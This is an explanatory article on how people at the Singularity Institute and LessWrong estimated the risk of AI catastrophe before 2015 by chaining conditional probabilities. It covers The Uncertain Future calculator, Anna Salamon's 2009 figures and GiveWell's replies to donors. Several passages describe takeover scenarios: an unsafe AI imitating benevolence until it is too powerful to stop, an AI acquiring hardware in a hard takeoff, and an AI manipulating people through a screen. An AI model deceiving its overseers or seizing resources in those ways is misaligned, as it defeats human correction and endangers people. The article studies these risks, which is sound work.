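# Early estimates of AI catastrophe as a chain of conditional probabilities, before 2015

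## What a chained estimate is and who made them

A chained estimate is a probability that a forecaster calculates by dividing the path to an outcome into stages, estimating how likely each stage is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident in much the same way. Between about 2008 and 2014, people in and around the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, used this method to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They included institute staff, a physicist, a philosopher and at least one persistent critic.

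The wording and number of their stages varied, but four recur. First, someone builds human-level AI, a machine with roughly the general problem-solving ability of a person. Second, that AI or its successors become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Third, the superintelligence is unfriendly, which was the institute's term for having goals that do not preserve what people value. Fourth, nobody corrects the mistake in time. Few of these writers multiplied numbers through every stage. Some stopped early, some used words like "probable" instead of numbers, and some gave only the framework and left the figures to readers.

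### The arithmetic

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability that B happens supposing that A has happened. The chain rule combines such probabilities into the probability that several things all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

In a made-up example, a traveller has to change planes, and there is a 30% chance that the first plane lands late. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the traveller misses the connection. If both happen, there is a 40% chance that every later flight is full and the traveller has to spend the night on a bench. Since 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, the chance of spending the night on a bench through this sequence of events is 6%.

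The 40% applies to evenings when planes run late and other stranded passengers want the same seats. On an ordinary evening the later flights might be full only 10% of the time. A forecaster who used that figure would get 1.5%, a quarter of the correct answer, and nothing in the arithmetic would reveal the mistake. The estimate also covers only one route to a night on the bench. The first plane might land on time and the airline might then cancel the second, with no seats left on anything else. If that happens on 2% of the days when the first plane is punctual, it adds 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4%, and brings the total chance to 7.4%.

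A product of probabilities also shrinks quickly as more are multiplied together. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), the institute's co-founder, gave an example from biology in a draft of the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene independently of the others, only 1 organism in 1,024 has the whole set. That figure depends on the genes being independent. If organisms always inherited the ten genes together, half of them would have the whole set, though each gene would be as common as before.

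For AI, with the four stages in order, the rule reads:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(superintelligent | built) × P(unfriendly | built and superintelligent) × P(uncorrected | built, superintelligent and unfriendly)

Multiplying the figures gives the exact probability of catastrophe if each figure is conditional on all the stages before it, catastrophe requires every stage, and the four stages together are enough for catastrophe, which the last one more or less guarantees by its meaning. If catastrophe can happen without one of the stages, the product is the probability of one route only, and the true figure is higher. So people who accept the multiplication rule and still disagree about the answer must disagree about the inputs or the choice of stages. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate detailed scenarios as too likely, and Yudkowsky later coined "multiple-stage fallacy" for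 getting a misleadingly low answer by splitting an outcome into many stages, but neither point shows that the rule is wrong.

A good part of the method's appeal is that it lets people locate their disagreements. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters, Bob and Jane, who disagree about AI and can find the particular beliefs that divide them and argue about those.

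### What the stages mean and where they came from

A probability for the first stage needs a date, since "by 2100" and "ever" are different questions. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave one in 1965. In a passage that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. That is a probability above one half, and it covers the first two stages at once, because Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Nobody had built one by the end of the century. By 2010 the institute was more cautious about dates. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) said that nobody could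 have much confidence in human-level AI arriving within a few decades, and that nobody could rule it out either. The paper gave no probability for this stage or any other.

Good's more lasting contribution was an argument for the second stage. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beats people at all intellectual activities will design better machines than people can. Those machines will design better ones again, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Earlier writers had already worried about machines overtaking people. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who was then running the institute, quoted Turing as one of them, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Good's 1965 argument added a mechanism, but it starts from a machine that is already well above human level. A chain that starts from human-level AI still has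 to explain how AI gets from one to the other.

Yudkowsky's chapter gives a reason to think that distance is short. Yudkowsky wrote that people picture intelligence as a scale from the village idiot to Einstein, but that this whole range is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. If so, an AI that reached the dot could soon be past it. However, this argument is about the distance between levels of intelligence, and gives little evidence of how fast an AI would move between them.

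In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered how fast an intelligence explosion would be. He acknowledged that many people had since questioned Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics called k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces in a reactor. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In the first man-made critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. For AI, the corresponding quantity is how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

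If the answer is less than one, the easy gains run out, and even very clever machines change little. If it is slightly above one, growth speeds up the way an economy does. Yudkowsky cited the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that the world economy would then double in between a month and a year, which leaves people some chance to react. If it is well above one, a single AI rewrites its own software, acquires more hardware and becomes far more capable than everyone else, which people in these circles called a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM". Yudkowsky argued for this last scenario but presented the whole question as an open problem.

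The middle case shows that the wording of a stage can greatly affect the estimate. Steady growth could still lead to superintelligence, only later and with more warning. The total includes that route if the forecaster's second stage is "AI becomes superintelligent", but not if it is "an intelligence explosion occurs".

Yudkowsky added that whether a hard takeoff is good or bad depends on what the AI is trying to achieve, which is why unfriendliness gets a separate probability. Good (1959) made a similar point much earlier in a lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said that the explosion might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

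The unfriendly AI that Yudkowsky and colleagues described in 2010 was indifferent to humans rather than hostile. Human survival takes energy and materials, and a superintelligence with almost any other purpose could find a use for those resources. The probability of the third stage therefore depends on what sort of goals AI developers are likely to produce. Yudkowsky's chapter leans towards pessimism, arguing that the space of possible minds is enormous and human minds occupy a tiny corner of it. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. But developers do not pick minds from that space at random, so its size does not settle the probability. The third figure has to reflect how well they can produce the kind of mind they intend.

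The last stage is that nobody repairs the machine's goals or switches it off before it is too late. The 2010 paper gives two reasons to expect this. An AI might become superintelligent faster than researchers and policymakers can develop safeguards, and an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was too powerful to stop. Both reasons assume that the earlier stages have happened. A forecaster who used the rate at which people catch dangerous software faults in general would ignore that condition, repeating the traveller's mistake about the full flights. The 2008 chapter adds that not knowing how to make an AI friendly is survivable if the builders know that they don't know, but that wrongly believing they have succeeded can lead to catastrophe. Builders with that belief would not be looking for anything to correct.

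### The institute, its readers and its donors

According to the history on its website, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, by the institute's account, he had realised that giving such a machine human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It also helped to found an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, acquired the conference, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the end of January. MIRI later put this name on copies of its older papers, so a paper from 2009 can carry the newer name.

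Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Yudkowsky, Hanson and others began writing on the group blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky moved to the new site in 2009. His daily posts there drew a large readership. Many readers were used to putting probabilities on their beliefs, so it was natural for them to ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

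They did not find it in the institute's main introductory text, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Yudkowsky had announced the draft as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, the institute's name for AI that stays benevolent as it improves itself. The chapter was published in 2008 in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and it gives no probability of catastrophe. Yudkowsky explained that we have statistics for asteroids and well-confirmed models that can cap the probability of proposed physics disasters, but neither for AI, and he thought this made AI more worrisome. One LessWrong commenter searched all 44 pages for an argument that others had asked to see, found nothing much like it, and offered the remark about asteroid statistics as the nearest thing.

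The missing number mattered because the institute was citing the risk to ask for donations. The sums were modest. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking project that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later put MIRI's budget at about $1 million a year. But donors could have spent the same money on something like malaria nets, for which somebody had already estimated the cost of saving a life. Several donors asked GiveWell for its view. In GiveWell's 2010 blog post *Singularity Summit*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, replied that the risks from AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was still not a strong opportunity for a donor.

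The comments under that post contain the clearest explanation of what an estimate was for. Nick Beckstead argued there that even very small probabilities could justify a donation. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive. An effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving this would lower the risk by one in a billion, saving seven lives in expectation. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve that much, but admitted that he could not show it.

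Karnofsky accepted the multiplication, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. But he refused to act on a probability when all he knew about it was that it seemed very low. He compared that to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising or threatening something so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. He could not comfortably place the institute's chance of success above any threshold, though he allowed that someone who was confident it exceeded, for example, 0.01% would reach a different conclusion. He therefore took the lack of statistics as a reason not to donate, whereas Yudkowsky took it as a reason to worry more. A chained estimate could help settle this only if its inputs deserved more confidence than a guess at the final answer would. Even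 then, it would give only the size of the risk, and a donor also needs to know how much of that risk a donation removes.

Karnofsky (2012) returned to the subject at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong. Supporters had often told him that "even an infinitesimal chance" of the institute being right was enough, given the stakes. He rejected this argument and noted that prominent people at the institute seemed to reject it too. The institute therefore had to argue for a probability that was not infinitesimal.

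Karnofsky offered only one figure of his own, and it was conditional. He put the probability of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring at over 90% if the institute built a superintelligence, did its best to make the goals friendly, had a hundred brilliant people check the proof, and switched the machine on. This is not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, since he did not say how likely anybody was to get that far. Within that limit, the figure makes the danger look greater, but it also weakens the case for donating because it implies that the research on offer would remove little of the risk.

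He also complained that the institute's arguments were too vague to rebut properly. Muehlhauser read a draft before it was posted and generally agreed. He replied that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but the institute had not yet answered them in clear argumentative writing.

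## The Uncertain Future: an online calculator for AI timelines (2009)

In 2009 the Singularity Institute released The Uncertain Future, a web tool that used a user's guesses about computers, brains and disasters to calculate when human-level AI was likely to arrive. It covered only the first of the four stages, but it divided that stage into smaller questions and combined the answers with explicit formulas.

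The notes that come with the code for the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future* list seven developers: Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov, Rolf Nelson, Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume. They did most of the work in the summer of 2008. The first five listed wrote a paper about the calculator for a European conference on computing and philosophy in July 2009, and the institute announced its release that December.

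In the paper, Rayhawk and colleagues complained that the best-known futurists each told a single story about AI. Their example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published a detailed timeline without saying how likely any of it was. Even experts tend to overestimate the likelihood of such stories. Forecasts that extend a historical trend can also fail, because the conditions behind the trend can change.

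The Uncertain Future had users enter a range of possible values for each factor, with probabilities attached. For many users, the storyline they had thought of as the main one held less than half of the total probability. Even if five independent things each have an 80% chance of going as expected, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

The formal framework was a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the continuous-time version, an item can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of its causes, so the net describes both whether and when things happen. Rayhawk and colleagues chose the arrows and let experts or users supply the numbers. They liked the framework partly because a forecaster could add a new factor without rebuilding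 the rest, and they hoped it would give people with different forecasting methods a common language.

### The questions

The Uncertain Future's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual if it is, what happens if a catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if better brains speed it up. The calculator covers these parts in nine questions.

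| Question | What the user enters |
|---|---|
| 1. Is non-biological human-level AI possible in principle? | One probability |
| 2. When will Moore's law level off? | A range of years |
| 3. How much computing power does it take to simulate a brain? | A range of computing speeds |
| 4. How much money will the best-funded brain-simulation project have for computers? | A range of sums |
| 5. When will people understand the brain well enough to simulate it? | A range of years |
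| 6. When will somebody build human-level AI without copying the brain? | A range of years |
| 7. How likely is a nuclear war that sets AI research back by decades? | A range of yearly rates for 2010 and another for 2070 |
| 8. How likely is some other disaster that does the same? | As for question 7 |
| 9. How much will intelligence enhancement speed up research? | Five sub-answers |

The makers listed published opinions beside most questions, often with a button that loaded a matching answer. They intended this to let a user who knew a lot about computers but nothing about nuclear war borrow an opinion on nuclear war and concentrate on the computer questions. For question 1, the button for the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that running a program is not enough for thinking, loaded 5%, and the button for Stephen Hawking loaded 90%. The makers inferred these figures from what the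 two men had written, and neither man had given the figure himself.

Most of the ranges are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A result at least ten times the middle value is therefore as likely as one at most a tenth of it. This suits a quantity like the computing power of a brain, where the estimates that the makers collected differed by a factor of more than ten thousand. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, much as adding them produces a bell curve, so it is a natural choice when uncertainty about a technology has several sources that multiply.

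A log-normal curve also needs a zero point, below which values are impossible. The calculator uses 1950 as the zero point for dates, roughly when serious work on AI began. If a user puts the middle of a curve at 2050, dividing or multiplying those 100 years by 1.5 gives 2017 or 2100, so the curve stretches further into the future than into the past.

Question 2 was an exception because users gave an ordinary bell curve for the year when Moore's law ends. But each extra two years of Moore's law doubles the hardware a dollar can buy, so the eventual ceiling on hardware per dollar is still log-normal. Some users wanted more control over the shape of their curves. The makers replied that "the world doesn't fit into a web app" and that the model had to stay manageable.

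### How the model combines the answers

The makers documented the calculation on a series of help pages, one for each output graph. The first graph shows when brain-like AI will exist, meaning AI that works by simulating a human brain in enough detail. *A5 Math* gives the formula, here for the year 2030:

P(brain-like AI by 2030) = P(possible in principle) × P(enough hardware by 2030) × P(enough brain knowledge by 2030)

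Made-up answers of 90%, 50% and 40%, for example, multiply to 18%. This is a short chained estimate, except that the user gives each probability without assuming that the other requirements are met. The model assumes that somebody builds the AI if all three are met.

The model calculates the hardware figure separately. The best-funded project has enough hardware if computing power per dollar, multiplied by the dollars it has, exceeds the computing power a brain simulation needs. The opinions in *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI* range from $1 million or less, if funders mostly ignore such projects, to about $500 million, if they treat AI like the Human Genome Project. If Moore's law lasts and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a project with 500 times the money can afford the same machine about nine doublings, or 18 years, sooner.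 The model uses a single unknown sum for the whole period, so a project's budget cannot grow as the technology becomes more promising.

The next graph adds AI that people design from a theory of intelligence, without copying the brain. Users give a range of dates for this in question 6, so half of the model consists of the kind of overall guess that the other half tries to improve on. The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* combines the two routes using the rule for "at least one":

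P(AI) = P(brain-like) + P(other) − P(brain-like) × P(other)

The last term corrects for the cases that the first two count twice. If brain-like AI has an 18% chance by 2030 and the other kind has 30%, the chance of at least one is 42.6%. Adding a route to AI can only raise this combined probability, which is a disjunction, although each requirement added to brain-like AI, a conjunction, can only lower the probability of that kind.

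Question 1 asks whether any non-biological AI is possible, but in these formulas the answer affects only the brain-like route. A user who gives AI a 5% chance of being possible, and then puts the middle of the question 6 curve at 2050, still gets a probability of at least 50% that AI exists by 2050. Users who noticed this could avoid it by including the same doubt in their answer to question 6.

Users next estimate the risk of a disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, that would halt AI research. This doesn't include catastrophes caused by AI. They set a yearly rate for 2010 and another for 2070, and the model draws a straight line between them on a logarithmic scale. Small yearly rates add up over decades. Martin Hellman of Stanford, in an estimate on the makers' list, put the chance of nuclear war between major powers at 1% a year. If that rate held for sixty years and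 every such war was bad enough to stop AI research, the chance of a halt in that time would be 45%.

*A8 Math* also allows for the user having misjudged how dangerous the world is. Each run of the model draws one number for the world's "disaster-proneness" and keeps it until the end. If the world is more prone to nuclear war in 2010 than the user expected, it is still more prone than expected in 2070. The model therefore links the same risk across different years, although it treats nuclear and other disasters as independent of each other.

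The last adjustment is for cleverer scientists. Four of the five sub-answers concern iterated embryo selection, a technique not yet available, in which biologists would breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory and select the most genetically promising each time. The fifth covers all other kinds of enhancement, and *Question 9* mentions brain-training games, drugs and brain-computer interfaces. The model starts with 100,000 ordinary researchers and adds the enhanced ones. *A9 Math* measures progress in "research years", each equal to the work the original 100,000 would do in a year. If 50,000 enhanced researchers each do the work of two ordinary ones, total output doubles, so two research years pass every calendar year. If the extra researchers have contributed ten research years by 2050, AI that would have arrived in 2060 arrives in 2050.

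The model assumes that people under 20 do no research, so embryo selection makes no difference until two decades after it starts. It also assumes that a million researchers get as much done in one year as a thousand do in a thousand years, which is hard to believe of any field where results depend on earlier ones. Enhanced scientists speed up AI in the model, but not dangerous technologies or further enhancement.

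The final graph shows the chance that either AI or a disaster has ended business as usual by each year. *A10 Math* applies the "at least one" rule again, treating the two as independent. If AI has a 60% chance by some date and disaster has 45%, the combined chance is 78%. The graph does not show which came first. The documentation is also a little unclear about whether the AI curve used here is itself corrected for the risk of disaster. According to *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, it can be, but the mathematical page includes only the speed-up from enhancement.

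Some of the calculator's outputs are easy to misread. One user got a 90% chance of some kind of AI by 2070 and a 48% chance of a disaster that would halt research. The 90% is conditional on business as usual, so it is not the user's overall probability that AI will exist by 2070. The user did not fully endorse the numbers because some of the questions seemed too crude.

A run of the model stops when AI arrives, when a disaster happens, or in 2070. The model doesn't include the probability that AI becomes superintelligent, that its goals are unfriendly, or that nobody corrects it. Its makers did write that an intelligence explosion could be catastrophic if the AI lacked human-friendly goals or drifted away from them, and they referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, users had to supply the three missing probabilities themselves. Salamon addressed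 later stages of the chain in a talk the same year.

### The case for working in pieces

The Uncertain Future argues that estimating the date in two ways, by combining the pieces and by guessing directly, is better than relying on one. It does not claim that combining the pieces always gives the better answer. If the two results differ wildly, at least one is wrong, and the user can look for the reason. The user may have had all the right pieces but combined them badly in their head, in which case the calculator helps. But the direct guess may have drawn on knowledge that none of the questions covered. In that case, The Uncertain Future admits, it is less obvious which estimate to trust.

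The other benefit, which the imaginary forecasters Bob and Jane illustrated, was finding the particular beliefs that divide two people. The tool can do this even if the final date is unreliable, as long as its questions cover the source of their disagreement. If they disagree about question 6, the tool only shows them two different curves.

The makers also advised users to widen their ranges, because people tend to be overconfident. They warned that users who started from the default settings would probably move too little, because people "anchor", or stay too close to any number they have just seen. The tool may encourage this by displaying default curves and other people's opinions next to the questions. Taking the questionnaire again later and averaging the answers might help.

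The calculator's creators told users not to adjust their probabilities out of caution, but to give high-stakes scenarios more weight when deciding what to do. They worried little about a user who gives 5% to something that better-informed people would put at one in a million, since anyone who says 5% already expects to end up near zero about 19 times out of 20. They worried more about a user who gives one in a million to something that deserves 5%. If one in a million is a sound estimate, the chance that later evidence raises it to 5% is at most 1 in 50,000. A forecaster who gets a tiny number by multiplying the probabilities of many stages is also claiming, perhaps without meaning to, that later evidence is very unlikely to raise it that far.

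### Inputs that rise and fall together

The biggest simplification the makers admitted was that the model treats a user's uncertainty about each variable as independent of the others, though they knew it isn't.

Their example was brain emulation. Nobody knew how finely a simulation would have to copy the brain. One that has to reproduce individual neurons will need more computing power, better scanning and more neuroscience than a coarser one. A user who learns that the hardware requirement is high should therefore also raise their estimate of the knowledge requirement, but the formula treats the two as independent.

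The same applies more widely if users are too optimistic about technology in general, or are unsure how fast society will progress. Many technologies could then all arrive early or all arrive late. The makers concluded that their model gave too little probability to both extremely early AI and a long stagnation.

As a made-up example, suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and AI is possible in both. In the easy world, a coarse copy of the brain is enough, and intelligence is simple enough that the other route to AI is easier too. In the hard world, the copy has to include every neuron, and all three items take longer. The three items are independent within each world.

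| | Easy world | Hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware by 2030 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Enough brain knowledge by 2030 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| AI by the other route by 2030 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Enough hardware by 2070 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Enough brain knowledge by 2070 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| AI by the other route by 2070 | 100% | 60% | 80% |

A user who does not know whether the world is easy or hard would enter the average for each probability, 20%. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 4% chance of AI by 2030. But the chance is 16% (40% × 40%) in the easy world and zero in the hard world, so the correct figure is the average of the two, 8%.

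At the late end, brain-like AI has an average chance of 64% of arriving by 2070, and the other route has an average chance of 80%. If we multiply their average chances of failure, the chance of no AI by 2070 is 36% × 20%, or about 7%. But the easy world always has AI by then, while in the hard world brain-like AI fails 64% of the time and the other route 40%, so both fail 25.6% of the time. Averaging the two worlds gives about a 13% chance of no AI by 2070. Correlation therefore makes both very early and very late AI more likely, and makes AI less likely to arrive in the decades in between.

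The probabilities of early and late AI rise for different reasons. Brain-like AI needs both hardware and knowledge, and the correlation makes them more likely to be ready together. This effect alone would make late AI less likely, since it lowers the chance that brain-like AI is still missing in 2070 from 36% to 32%. Late AI becomes more likely only because both routes are slow in the hard world, so neither is a reliable backup for the other. The makers' brain-emulation example therefore explains the extra early probability, while the extra late probability depends on their broader point about technologies in general. The result also depends on the figures. If the other route were almost certain to succeed by 2030 in the easy world and had no chance in the hard one, correlation could make early AI slightly less likely.

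The chain rule would have given the right answer for 2030. Hardware is ready by then only in the easy world, where brain knowledge has a 40% chance, so the chance of both is 20% × 40%, or 8%. Users had nowhere to enter that 40%. The makers wanted to keep the questionnaire short, and asking for every such conditional probability would have made it much longer. But a Bayes net can handle the problem with one more variable, for how finely a simulation has to copy the brain, and an arrow from it to each of the two requirements.

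## Anna Salamon's back-of-the-envelope calculation (2009)

Anna Salamon, one of the makers of The Uncertain Future, gave the first and last talks at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. She had recently joined the institute's research staff and, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), had previously worked at NASA. In her opening talk, she argued qualitatively for the later stages of the chain. In her closing talk, she put rough numbers on those stages and estimated how many lives a donation or a few hours of work might save.

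### Four claims without numbers

According to a rough live transcript of the opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon claimed that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us, and that a controlled one could save us. She gave no probabilities and said almost nothing about the first stage, except that nobody knew the year and that her argument did not rely on Moore's law.

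For the first claim, she argued that hardly any goal is perfectly satisfied by the world as it is, so a smarter agent will find more ways to rearrange the world to suit its goal. Past a certain point, the best way to pursue almost any long-term goal is to build something more intelligent that shares that goal. The AI wouldn't need a body at first. If it controlled the pixels on a screen, it could persuade people to act for it.

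The second claim rested mainly on how easy software is to copy and edit. If the first AI could run on an ordinary computer, the world already had enough personal computers to run billions of copies. Researchers could test a change to a digital mind in minutes, whereas raising a child takes twenty years. These are reasons an explosion could be fast, but they don't show how likely a fast one is. David Wood (2009), in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a summary posted the same day, recorded the conclusion that we can't rule out a fast explosion.

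Salamon devoted much of her third claim to answering people who expected a superintelligence to spare us. Some thought it would want humans as trading partners, but she replied that it could make better partners out of the same matter. Others thought it would leave us alone as we leave ants alone. She answered that people have left fewer things alone as they have found more uses for them. Both replies assume her first claim, that the AI can rearrange matter more or less as it likes, so someone who doubted that claim could still hope for trade.

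According to the transcript, Salamon said at one point that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "would" kill us and at another that it "could". The difference matters a great deal for estimating a probability, but in quickly typed notes it may only be a slip.

On the fourth claim, she compared controlling an intelligence explosion already under way to controlling an atomic bomb as it goes off. The builders therefore have to get the AI's goals right beforehand. She thought this was difficult but not hopeless, because they need to design only one predictable mind, not predict what every possible mind would do.

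### The four figures

The closing talk was called "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters". Salamon began by complaining that people choose roles rather than goals. For example, they spend years in medical school because they like the idea of being a doctor, without doing basic research on the alternatives. Using AI risk as her worked example, she recommended writing down even a bad estimate, not trusting it too much, and redoing it more carefully if the stakes look high.

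The best record of her inputs is *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post by a LessWrong reader who used them in their own calculation.

| Stage | Salamon's figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody eventually builds AI, before humanity dies some other way | 80% | 80% |
| The AI will kill us | 80% | 64% |
| We manage safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work will save us | 30% | 7.7% |

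A commenter added that the second figure was for AI without safeguards, and the third stage makes sense only if that is so. The post gives the result as 7%, although the four figures multiply to 7.68%. The LessWrong poster explained in a comment that this was the chance that the institute's current work would save the world. A writer blogging from the hall for The New Atlantis (2009), an American journal, also heard 7% but took it to be the chance of the world ending, which can't be right because the last two stages are favourable outcomes.

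Neither account reports a probability of catastrophe from Salamon, but her figures imply one. By her estimates, there is a 64% chance that somebody builds an AI that would kill us without safeguards, and a 60% chance that the safeguards fail. The product is 38.4%, more than five times the number the blogger took for the risk.

Her second figure, 80%, combines two of the usual four stages: the chance that the AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone and the chance that its goals lead it to do so. A critic who doubts the intelligence explosion and one who expects AI to be benevolent would both have to lower this figure, and the calculation would not show that their objections differ.

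The 7.68% is best understood as the difference between the risk of catastrophe with and without the current work. On the most natural reading of the last stage, safeguards would have failed without the current work in 30% of the futures in which they succeed. The chance of managing safeguards without that work is then 28%, which makes the probability of catastrophe 64% × 72%, or about 46.1%. The current work lowers this to 38.4%. If the 30% instead means only that current work contributes to the safeguards, some of those futures would have turned out well anyway, and the benefit is smaller.

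The danger of catastrophe and the value of current work can also move in opposite directions. If the chance of managing safeguards fell from 40% to 20%, the probability of catastrophe would rise to 51.2%, but the benefit of current work would halve. Karnofsky's 90% figure for a superintelligence built by the institute also raised the estimated danger while lowering the estimated value of the work.

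### What a dollar buys

To turn this into advice for a donor, Salamon multiplied the 7% by the roughly 7 billion people alive, which gave 490 million lives in expectation. She then divided that by the effort involved. A LessWrong commenter later quoted the result from the transcript as "per half day of time, something like 800 lives", with the same number for each $100 of funding, or eight lives per dollar.

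Neither the live blog nor the LessWrong discussions record the total cost or total hours that she divided by. If she only divided the 490 million lives by a total, that total would have been about $61 million, or 612,500 half-days. At 250 working days a year, that is around 1,200 years of one person's work at $50,000 a year. These figures are roughly consistent, but this is a reconstruction, and she may have made other adjustments.

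Dividing the total in this way gives the average effect of a dollar, but a donor needs to know the effect of the next one. That could be much smaller if the best researchers already have funding, or much larger if the project is about to close for lack of money. The extra work also has to be useful and finished before anyone builds the AI. Salamon's 30% presumably covers both conditions for the work as a whole, but each addition may not be equally likely to meet them.

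The answer is so large mainly because so many lives are at stake. If all four of Salamon's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, correcting them would cut the product by a factor of sixteen, to 0.48%, and a dollar would still save half a life. In 2009 GiveWell expected the health charity VillageReach to save lives for under $1,000 each. With the cost of the AI work held fixed, the 7% would have to fall to about 1 in 114,000 before saving a life that way cost $1,000. One LessWrong reader built a calculator for the estimate, with defaults meant to match Salamon's numbers, and found that almost any research on existential risks gave huge returns.

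Counting future generations makes the probabilities matter even less. In another LessWrong exchange, about a figure of 10^18 expected lives for a dollar a year, a reader suggested discounting lives far in the future. Someone else calculated that a discount of 5% a year over 300 years would divide the total by only 2.3 million, leaving more than 400 billion lives.

The result is less startling when expressed as a reduction in the risk of extinction. Saving eight lives out of 7 billion per dollar is equivalent to reducing that risk by about one in a billion. A LessWrong reader calculated that, at this rate, doubling the institute's budget for a year would have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting extinction, and did not find that obviously crazy. But Beckstead had suggested a reduction of about one in a billion for a whole lifetime of donations, and the reduction in Salamon's calculation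 is slightly larger for each dollar.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another LessWrong post, reached a similar answer through different stages. It started with a 10% risk from AI and supposed that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of researchers who did not yet take safety seriously but could be convinced. If the risk falls by the same proportion, each dollar reduces it by 0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × $100,000), or three in a billion. The post converted this to a little over two lives per dollar, but with 7 billion people the figure should be 21. Its author was "instantly suspicious of the model" because the answer was so large. The agreement with Salamon adds little support to either estimate, since both calculations multiply a guess by 7 billion and divide by a sum that a medium-sized charity could raise.

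### Clean and messy worlds

The reader who had recorded Salamon's inputs thought they suited only one kind of future. In a "clean" world (20% likely, according to the post), intelligence is a definite quantity, like the number of neutrons in a reactor, and AI progress is fast. In a "messy" world (60%), intelligence depends on the environment, as fitness does in biology. Progress is slower, and developers rely on experiments because they can't prove much about what their systems will do. The remaining 20% covered everything else, for which the reader made no calculation.

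| | Clean world | Messy world |
|---|---|---|
| AI eventually built | 80% | 70% |
| AI will kill us | 80% | 80% |
| We manage safeguards | 40% | 30% |
| Current work will save us | 30% | 20% |
| Product of the four | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Probability of this world | 20% | 60% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The post rounds down at each step and gets 1.4% and 1.8%, which the reader considered about equal. The messy column also assumes that an institute is working on making messy AI friendly, but the reader knew of no such institute.

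The two kinds of work can interfere with each other. The reader believed the institute favoured clean designs and discouraged work on messy ones. If the world is messy, this discouragement leaves fewer careful people working on the kind of AI that somebody will build, so a donation to the institute might do slight harm. Research on making messy AI safe would not do comparable harm in a clean world, provided the researchers avoided reckless tests. The reader therefore leaned towards the messy work, and above all wanted evidence about which world we are in.

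The product in Salamon's calculation can never be negative, because every input is a probability and the last is the chance that the work saves us. A forecaster who thinks the work might backfire has to subtract the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and the chain has no stage for that. With the same figures, the probability of catastrophe is 38.4% in the clean world and 39.2% in the messy one, so a donor would need to consider the distinction even though someone who wanted to know only how dangerous AI is could ignore it.

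Other readers doubted that the conflict was so sharp. One saw no reason to suppress either kind of research, since ideas from one often help the other. Another defended the institute's focus, arguing that most academics already worked on messy AI, so an extra researcher would achieve more on the clean kind. The post's author replied that very few of those academics were trying to make messy AI friendly, and added that the best actions would still conflict even if all the numbers were much smaller.

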